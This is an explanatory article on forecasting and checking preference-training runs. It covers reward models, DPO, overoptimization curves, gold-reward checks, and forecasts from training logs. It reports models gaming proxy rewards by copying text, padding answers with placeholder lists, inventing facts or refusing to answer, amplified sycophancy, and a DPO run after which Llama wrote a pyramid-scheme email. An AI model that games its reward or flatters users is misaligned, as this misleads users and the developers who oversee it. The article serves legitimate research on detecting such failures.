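# Can the outcome of preference training be predicted? Forecasts and checks for language models tuned on human or AI preferences

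## What a preference-training run optimises, and how it can go wrong

Preference training adjusts a language model after its main training. People, or other models used in their place, compare several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. This usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Each execution of preference training is called a run, and researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Some runs use reinforcement learning to raise a learned score, and others train directly on the marked comparisons. Both kinds can make the model better or worse, and the number that the run optimises usually goes up in either case.

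A coding error can make a run optimise for the outputs people like least, and an early OpenAI experiment is an unusually clear example. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human comparisons. In one task, the model continued short excerpts from books, and labelers picked the happiest of four continuations. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. A reorganisation of the code then accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model received the highest reward for the text labelers liked least. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

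A reversed reward would normally have wrecked the text. The training signal combines the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's English, and according to OpenAI's public account, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. If each part had changed sign once, the run would have rewarded drift, which ends in gibberish. The outcome makes sense if one flip reversed the whole signal and the other restored the penalty. In effect, the run minimised the reward while still penalising drift from fluent English, so it found the worst output that was still well written.

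The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop production, so that any labeler could halt a run. Reading a few samples halfway through would have been enough to catch this bug, without a forecast. Most bad runs contain no such bug, though, and understanding how they go wrong requires looking at the objective in some detail.

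### From comparisons to a score

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the judge preferred. Comparisons are easier to collect consistently than ratings. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing output.

To turn comparisons into a score, most developers use a model of pairwise choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each response y a number r(y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

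P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, r(y), for a response. The developer trains it to make the observed choices likely by minimising −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) over all pairs, where y₁ is the preferred response. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so one response can score higher than another even when both are bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the raw score doesn't measure how good a response is in absolute terms.

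The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs it orders correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. A score of 100% against human labels is unrealistic because people disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four samples themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Ranking accuracy also counts every pair equally and depends heavily on where the pairs came from.

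### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence of π from the starting policy π₀, which is usually the SFT model. KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy gives more weight to responses that were unlikely under π₀. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀. The penalty preserves fluent language and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over its tokens.

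The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, let Z be the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

To check this, solve that line for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first part does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes where the two policies are the same. Training therefore reweights the responses the model could already produce, multiplying each one's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is very large, the probabilities barely change. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its weight on the highest-reward response it can give.

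A real run only approximates the formula. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the computed optimum on a task where they knew the reward function. After two million training samples a clear gap remained, which longer training largely closed. They also found that β alone is a poor predictor of how far a policy will move from the starting model, because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances. For some experiments they instead adjusted β during the run to reach a chosen KL, 6 nats for one style task and 10 for another (a nat is the unit of KL when using natural logarithms).

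### Training on pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution round. If a policy π is the optimum for some reward, one can recover that reward from the policy:

r(y) = β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β·log Z.

The first term on the right is the policy's implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

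L = −log σ( β·log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β·log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] ),

averaged over all pairs, with y₁ preferred and y₂ rejected.

A DPO run doesn't need a separate reward model or samples from the policy during training. Each update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and the gap can widen even while the preferred response loses probability, which is called likelihood displacement. DPO also still relies on an imperfect score, because the implicit reward comes from the same finite and noisy pairs. Zhao concludes that direct methods change where the proxy appears but don't remove the risk of optimising it too far.

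### Proxy reward, gold reward and true quality

A preference-training run optimises a score called the proxy reward. To check whether a rising proxy reward reflects real improvement, a developer needs a better measure that the run does not optimise, called a gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could not afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked both rewards. Their curves show overoptimization, the stage of a run in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls.

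A gold reward only approximates true quality, which is what the developer and the users want, and even human judgments can differ from it. In the summarisation half of the 2019 work, labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the source. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Their explanation is that they had asked labelers to penalise inaccuracy without mentioning copying, and that a labeler in a hurry can quickly verify a copied sentence.

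That run had no sign error, and the optimisation succeeded. Asking the same labelers again would only have confirmed the result, and Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to have a model judged by the people whose choices trained it. The researchers found the copying by counting repeated sentences and reading the outputs themselves.

### What "improve" and "degrade" can mean

People who say that a run improved a model often mean that it raised average quality over all prompts. A developer may care more about one behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a request or invents a reference, or about one group of prompts, such as medical questions. Either can move in the opposite direction to the average. If 95% of prompts gain 0.1 points of quality and the other 5% lose a full point, the average rises by 0.045 even though the model is much worse on that 5%. Similarly, Zhao notes that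 ranking accuracy can be high on held-out pairs despite systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it for one group of prompts, those where the user's stance is false, as the average rate at which the model endorses that stance. The definition excludes mistakes the model would make with no stance in the prompt. This rate can rise even as average quality improves.

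In their analysis of the optimum, the change that training causes in a behaviour scales with p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's rate on a given prompt before training. If the model never endorses the false claim before training, there is nothing to amplify. But the factor multiplying p(1 − p) can be large, so a small p doesn't guarantee a small change.

### Three responses

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses: A is dull, B is good, and C is a rare bad answer that the reward model overrates.

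| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| True quality | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Before training, the expected proxy reward is 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.42, and the expected true quality is 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.37.

At the optimum for β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(3) = 20.09, which gives 0.600, 1.060 and 0.201. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.861, gives the new probabilities 0.322, 0.570 and 0.108. The expected proxy reward is then 0.570 + 3 × 0.108, or 0.89, and the expected true quality is 0.570 − 2 × 0.108, or 0.35. For β = 2 the multipliers are exp(0), exp(0.5) and exp(1.5), and for β = 0.5 they are exp(0), exp(2) and exp(6), which is about 403.

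| β | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality | KL from start (nats) | Ranking accuracy on pairs from this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | −0.69 | 1.97 | 11% |

As β falls, the proxy reward rises at every step. True quality rises slightly to a peak near β = 1.8, then falls, and by β = 1 it is lower than with no training. A developer who chose β by proxy reward would pick the row of the table with the lowest true quality.

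The last column shows how often the proxy reward model correctly ranks two different responses drawn from the same policy. Two draws from the starting policy give A and B with probability 2 × 0.60 × 0.39 = 0.468, A and C with probability 0.012, and B and C with probability 0.0078, so they differ with probability 0.4878. The reward model ranks A and B correctly but gets both pairs with C wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 0.468/0.4878, or 96%, which most developers would consider very good. On pairs from the policy trained with β = 0.5, its accuracy is 11%, even though its scores have not changed, because training moved the policy towards C, the response it misranks.

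C is so damaging because it is rare under the starting policy but has a high proxy reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works out a general version. The starting model has one good output and K bad ones, which have a small total probability ε. The true objective scores each bad output one point below the good one, but the proxy scores it above the good one by a margin γ. On samples from the starting model, the proxy's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, this error is only 0.04, yet the bad outputs have more than half of the optimised policy's probability once β falls below about 0.22.

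Expert labels on ordinary samples correct this slowly because those samples rarely contain the problem. In their model, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. They propose labelling samples from a different distribution, weighted towards what an optimised policy might produce, and prove that this removes the factor 1/ε. The guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the proxy, which they concede one typically cannot verify. In their experiments on clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, the exploitation remained after they corrected the proxy with labels on ordinary samples, but labels on samples from the new distribution reduced it.

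Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare responses with very high reward can reverse the direction in which a behaviour changes as optimisation gets stronger. A trial run with weak optimisation may therefore show an improvement that stronger optimisation against the same reward model would undo. In the example, a trial at β = 2 comes out well, but the developer can't infer from it how a run at β = 0.5 would turn out.

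Real models have too many possible responses to list, so C has to stand for a whole type of answer, but the calculation also works on samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the same exponential weights to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt and calculates the gold reward that the reweighted policy would get, without any training. The method needs a gold reward, and it cannot weight a type of response that is missing from the sample.

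### When a developer can look

Before the run, a developer has the preference data, the reward model and the starting policy, and can read the data, sample responses and reweight them. In the example, the chance of drawing C at least once is 63% with 100 samples and 95% with 300. If C is drawn, sorting the samples by proxy reward puts it at the top, where a person reading the first few would see it. Sampling and sorting take little effort, but knowing that C is bad is difficult because it requires a judgement from outside the reward model.

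During the run, the developer can examine the policy's own output. Zhao's list of things to monitor includes KL divergence from the starting model, the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses, held-out preference accuracy and the examples with the most extreme rewards. A gold reward is also worth monitoring if the developer can afford one. In the example, about one response in nine is C by the time the policy reaches the optimum for β = 1, so casual reading would find it. Reading samples could easily have caught OpenAI's sign error too. The 2019 team collected human labels during some of its runs but reports that it often missed declines in label quality until training was over, so collecting data during a run helps only if someone checks it in time.

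After the run and before release, the developer can compare the finished model with the starting one on measures that the run did not optimise. This is the time to test specific behaviours on specific groups of prompts, because an overall preference score may hide changes in either. It is also the last point at which a bad result wastes only the training run. OpenAI's researchers found their sign error at this stage, later than they would have liked but before it could do any harm outside the company.

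After release, a model receives many more prompts than it did in testing, including ones that no test set contained. A fault that appears once in 10,000 responses will probably not show up in a test of 1,000 prompts, but it will appear about a hundred times a day in a product that gives a million responses daily. Developers can then use complaints and usage data to find faults that every earlier check missed. By then, users have received the bad answers, and the developer has to withdraw the model or repair it while people are still using it.

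## Proxy reward against a held-out gold reward

Finding the point where a run stops helping requires measuring gold reward repeatedly as the proxy reward rises. Before 2022, researchers had often noticed overoptimization but had not measured it carefully. Gao and colleagues were able to measure it because their gold reward came from a model rather than people. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

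They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In nearly all of the RL runs, they set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward did not penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

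Results on a single prompt look erratic, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge". Of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy reward than "A sponge" but a far lower gold reward. Of 30,000, it was a response about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above "A sponge", though few people would agree.

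### Two curves and their peaks

The curves plot gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With scores shifted so that the starting policy gets zero, the average gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β·log d).

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the measurements, separately for each method. This β is not the KL coefficient of the previous section, which a developer chooses before a run. A larger α makes the curve rise more steeply at first, and a larger β makes it bend down sooner.

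Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which puts the peak at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). For RL the slope is α − β·log d − β, which puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β·exp(α/β − 1). (The caption to the paper's plot of peak best-of-n scores gives α/2β, which is the peak's distance, not its height.) If optimisation continues, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL. The RL curve returns to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL. Beyond that point, the policy has a lower gold reward than it did at the start of the run.

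Neither formula comes from a theory. The RL curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of a run. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this defect, but these fitted or extrapolated worse.

Noise in the proxy alone would not make gold reward peak. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Each additional point of proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by Var(gold)/[Var(gold) + Var(noise)], or half a point when the variances are equal. This fraction is always positive, so gold reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy.

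Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the policy moving away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may simply score length, and the policy can keep lengthening its answers well after the extra length stops being useful.

### How much of the peak is knowable beforehand

Gao and colleagues forecast only one result before measuring it. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. They chose the RL formula after seeing all the RL curves, so extrapolating it is a weaker test. Both tests use gold measurements from the early part of the curve being predicted, which a developer without a gold reward wouldn't have.

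The peak can also be forecast from other runs. The constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, and for RL a single α works for every size, so a developer who has measured the curves for several small reward models could estimate the peak for a larger one before using it. The policy's size seems to matter less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one gained less. Only two sizes were compared, but the result suggests that a run on a small policy could show roughly where a larger one will peak.

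The exponential in the RL formula makes an estimate of the peak imprecise, but if the formula holds, a rough estimate is good enough because the curve is flat around its top. Suppose a developer thinks that α/β is 3, which puts the peak at 55 nats, and the true value is 3.3. The real peak is then at 99 nats, so a 10% error in the ratio nearly doubles the KL. Stopping at 55 nats still gives up only about 4% of the best possible gain. Running to 99 nats when the peak is at 55 gives up about 6%.

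The amount of preference data also moves the peak. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more data helped, but they found no simple rule for how much.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a rule. Its theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then shows that the average gain cannot exceed

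σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL the policy may spend, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons say nothing about most of the responses the policy could now reach. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

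The experiments behind this rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose with √log M as predicted, and an ordinary square root or a straight line fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, though, plain log M fitted almost as well as √log M, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments cover best-of-n and reweighted samples but no trained policies. RL needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget in nats for one doesn't apply to the other. And since p and σ are unknown in practice, a developer can use the rule to adjust a budget that worked before, but not to choose the first one.

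Training directly on preference pairs seems to follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using win rates against the dataset's own answers, judged by GPT-4, as the gold reward. It reports that the RL formula fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

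A developer can predict the peak fairly well using gold measurements from related runs or from the early part of the same run. For a first run with a new kind of reward model and new data, the developer has no α or β to put into the formula.

### Gold reward that levels off

Developers normally use a KL penalty, and overoptimization can be milder with one. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama policy with 1 billion for 600 steps, using a KL coefficient of 0.005. They built one proxy reward model on each of the same two base models and ran all four combinations of policy and proxy three times each. Their gold reward is the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

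The paper takes its vocabulary from economics, where rent is income that a firm gets by working the rules and not by producing anything of value. Wang and colleagues put all rewards on one scale, measured in standard deviations over the starting policies' responses, and define the rent of a response as its proxy reward minus its gold reward. For a whole run they compute a capture index,

1 − (gain in gold reward)/(gain in proxy reward).

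If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in gold reward. An index of 0 means that the two rewards rose equally, and an index above 1 means that gold reward has fallen below its starting value.

At the end of training, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the two combinations with a Qwen policy and 0.61 and 0.66 for the two with a Llama policy. All four are below 1, so every combination still improved on its starting policy by the gold measure. In one Qwen run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while the proxy reward kept rising. The index grew from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Simple noise in the proxy would have kept the index roughly constant from the beginning, so the proxy's errors must have become more important as the policy changed.

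Training the proxy on more preference data reduced the problem. When Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses and kept the one with the highest proxy reward, the average index was 0.42 for a proxy trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for one trained on 20,000, and 0.17 for one trained on 80,000.

The average stayed level, but the models' behaviour changed substantially. Wang and colleagues asked the finished models 300 factual questions and roughly 300 questions about made-up studies, laws, novels and other things. To answer the second kind honestly, a model has to say that it cannot verify the item.

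| Policy | Proxy it trained against | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

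Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered nearly every question and invented details when they lacked the information, while those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up. A Llama policy answered 35% of ordinary factual questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards, in runs where gold reward rose and then held steady. On the starting policies' responses, the gold reward models scored invented details about one standard deviation below an honest admission of not knowing. But the prompts on which Wang and colleagues tracked gold reward include few questions without an answer, so the change in behavior barely affected the average.

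Checking what each proxy rewards would have correctly predicted the direction of training for the Qwen proxy but misled a developer about the Llama proxy. On responses from the starting policies, the Qwen proxy scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, and training moved both policies toward invention. The Llama proxy scored the two about equally on the Qwen policy's responses and scored invention 0.56 higher on the Llama policy's, yet training cut invention from 95% to 30%. The check compared only invention and honest uncertainty, but training moved the policies to a different kind of answer that the Llama proxy scored well. A later section covers a more systematic way to make such forecasts.

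Both proxies scored sycophantic responses, which adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user, about the same as responses that didn't adopt it. The rate of sycophancy changed little during training. An error may stay about as common as it was if the proxy neither penalizes nor rewards it, but is likely to become more common if the proxy gives it extra reward.

### Gold reward that falls

A second experiment found a real decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's responses on prompts and rubrics not used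 in training. GPT-4o-mini's score is the proxy reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score is the gold reward.

On the medical test, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the science test, the gold score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

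Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge cannot explain the downturn in the gold curve, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. They admit that a judge that becomes harsher as the style of the responses changes could cause the downturn. The placeholder lists make that unlikely to be the main explanation.

Model size doesn't explain why gold reward levelled off in one experiment and fell in the other. Both used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, and gold reward fell for these in the rubric experiment too. Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can drift. Gao and colleagues' results support this, since they used no penalty and saw gold reward fall. Yang and colleagues report no KL coefficient.

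The direct evidence for the penalty's effect is weaker than the explanation suggests. In a single exploratory run with a coefficient of 0.001, a fifth of the usual value, gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak. The drop was at most 0.007 in the runs with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, but it ranged from 0 to 0.10 in the main runs, so 0.067 is not unusual.

The test prompts are another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues measured gold reward on prompts from the same collection that they used for training. Yang and colleagues deliberately used prompts from outside the training distribution, where a habit that satisfies the training rubrics is less likely to help. They did not report the stronger judge's scores on the training prompts, so we cannot tell how much of the fall comes from the change of prompts. Gold reward can also fall without such a change, as it did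 in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Most likely both the KL penalty and the prompts matter. Separating their effects would require running the rubric experiment with several KL coefficients and using the gold judge to score responses to both sets of prompts.

### What a gold check costs and what stopping achieves

The resources needed for checking depend mostly on the gold reward. Wang and colleagues scored responses to 500 prompts every 10 steps, or about 30,000 responses per run, compared with the 307,000 that the policy generated for training. Their two gold models ran on the same four-GPU machine as the other reward models, so checking needed no extra hardware.

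Gold checks cost Yang and colleagues more, because their gold judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge. On the science prompts, 600 training steps involve roughly 610,000 gradings by the training judge, and 30 gold checks on the full set of 703 test prompts involve about 21,000 gradings. If the gradings were equally long, the checks would cost about two thirds as much as all the grading done for training. The test rubrics are shorter, so the true share is lower. Using the gold judge for every training response would have multiplied the training grading bill by 20.

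How often to check depends on how fast the gold reward falls. In the science run it fell about 21 points in 400 steps, or roughly one point between checks. If the developer had checked and saved the model only every 100 steps, the nearest saved version could have been 50 steps from the peak. At that average rate it would have been two or three points worse, though probably less, because the curve is flatter near the top. In the Qwen run that levelled off, checking every 100 steps would have lost almost no quality. The start of a run can need more frequent checks. In a pilot, Wang and colleagues found that the policy had already moved more than 4 nats before their first check, so they switched to checking every 10 steps.

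Frequent checks can make a run seem to have peaked and declined when nothing has changed, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. In simulations with no true decline, Wang and colleagues found an average apparent drop of 0.09 standard deviations. Averaging each check with its neighbours reduced the drop to 0.02. This effect may explain some of the three-point decline on the medical test, but it is far too small to explain the fall on the science test. A developer who stops at the first lower reading may stop too soon. It is safer to save the model at each check, continue until gold reward has clearly declined, and go back to the best saved version.

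Returning to an earlier checkpoint can recover a lot of the lost performance. Yang and colleagues' remedy instead removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always rewarded. With half of the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.4% on the science test late in training, compared with 50.4% without the remedy. But the untreated policy had reached 67.5% at its peak, and its peak of 31.2% on the medical test was also higher than the remedy's late average of 30.1%. The remedy helps mostly by slowing the decline, so it is more useful to developers who can't run regular gold checks than to those who can use a gold judge to stop at the peak.

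When gold reward levels off, stopping training saves compute but does little to improve quality. The Qwen run that peaked at step 370 continued for another 230 steps, or about three hours on four GPUs, with no measurable change.

A KL penalty can have much the same effect as stopping a run early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, runs with different penalties reached the same gold reward at the same KL, and a stronger penalty only stopped the policy earlier. They caution that this may depend on their settings. A developer has to choose the penalty before the run, but can find the peak in gold reward by measuring it during the run.

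Stopping at the peak also protects only what the gold reward measures. It is unclear whether stopping there would have prevented the invented facts and refusals to answer in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. They kept only the final version of each RL policy, so nobody can test the models as they were at step 370. A developer who wants to know would need to keep earlier versions and test them directly for both problems.

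To get beyond the peak, a developer has to improve the reward signal, for example by collecting fresh preferences on the current policy's responses and training a new reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this raise the final gold reward by β·d·log k, if the fitted constants stay the same between rounds and the distances d add across rounds. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

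Another way is to use some gold scores in training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random share of responses and subtracted a penalty for excessive rent. Because the gold reward was no longer independent, they used judges from a different model family to compare the final policy's responses with the starting policy's. The final policy won 67% of comparisons without gold scores in training, 71% with gold scores on 20% of responses, and 76% with gold scores on all of them. Scoring only 2% of responses and making the penalty ten times as heavy as in the 20% run hardly helped, with a win rate of 67%. Two common remedies that need no gold reward did worse than no remedy. The policy won 60% with a penalty on length and 61% when trained on the lower of two proxy scores.

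### Forecasting a run from its own early log

Every training run already logs its reward, so forecasting from the first part of that log would take much less work than regular gold checks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods can make such forecasts in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 682 public training runs of several kinds, including a test set of 150 RL runs. Each forecaster is given the first 20% of a run and predicts the logged metric at eight later points. The language models also receive the run's settings, a description and parts of its code.

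On the RL runs, Claude Opus 5 had a skill score of 0.43, and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison had 0.13. To calculate the score, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecaster's average error on each run by the error from a baseline that repeats the last observed value. They then subtract the geometric mean of these ratios from 1. A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5's errors were therefore typically 43% smaller than the baseline's, and the curve-fitting method's were 13% smaller.

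Scores depend heavily on which model makes the forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.35, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15 and would have done better by repeating the last value. Loss curves from pretraining are much easier to forecast, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 0.70 and the best curve fitter 0.66. On reward curves, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 with the description and the code, and 0.33 without them.

The more serious limitation for preference training is that the forecasters predict the run's own logged metric, which is usually the proxy reward. A perfect forecast for the medical run of Yang and colleagues would have correctly predicted that the proxy score would keep rising, but it would not have shown that gold reward would peak at step 240. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found formulas that described gold reward well, but they never found a satisfactory one for the proxy reward, which is the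 only one of the two that a developer gets without extra measurement.

A forecast could still help a developer choose which of several runs to continue. Given 20% of each pretraining run, GPT-5.6 Sol could pick one run per group and end very close to the best final loss. On the RL groups, choosing by its forecasts was no better than keeping whichever runs were ahead at the time.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the log can be used to predict outright failure. They compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was 10% away, the language models did so between 61% and 67% of the time.

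This is too weak to serve as an alarm during training. When one false alarm was allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures. A simple threshold on KL divergence did better, but 38 of the 100 failures were included because their KL had crossed that same threshold. A run whose proxy reward rises smoothly while its gold reward falls would also not show up as a failure in a reward log.

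Other logged measurements may be more informative. In the science run of Yang and colleagues, every response late in training hit the length limit, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, was lower than in the runs with the remedy. Neither measurement requires a gold judge. But Yang and colleagues averaged entropy over steps 300 to 600, when gold reward had already passed its peak, so it is unclear whether these signs would have appeared in time to stop the run.

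## Training for refusals that reduced refusals

The loss in DPO, like the reward in RL, can improve while the model gets worse at what the training is meant to teach. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. The loss fell, but the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusing was the only aim of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

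Razin and colleagues used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should decline. They trained on 85% of the prompts and tested on the rest, about 65. The model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, with refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the winner, though choosing at random led to similar results. They made one pass over about 370 training pairs in batches of 32, or about 12 updates, with β = 0.1.

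Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. With 65 prompts, a measured refusal rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain drops of this size. One training prompt was a request for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined twice in nearly the same words before training, but wrote the email afterwards.

### How the margin can grow while refusals disappear

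For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so on these pairs it rewards preferring one refusal to the other. It does not directly penalise complying, because neither response complies. Under likelihood displacement, both refusals lose probability, which has to go to other responses.

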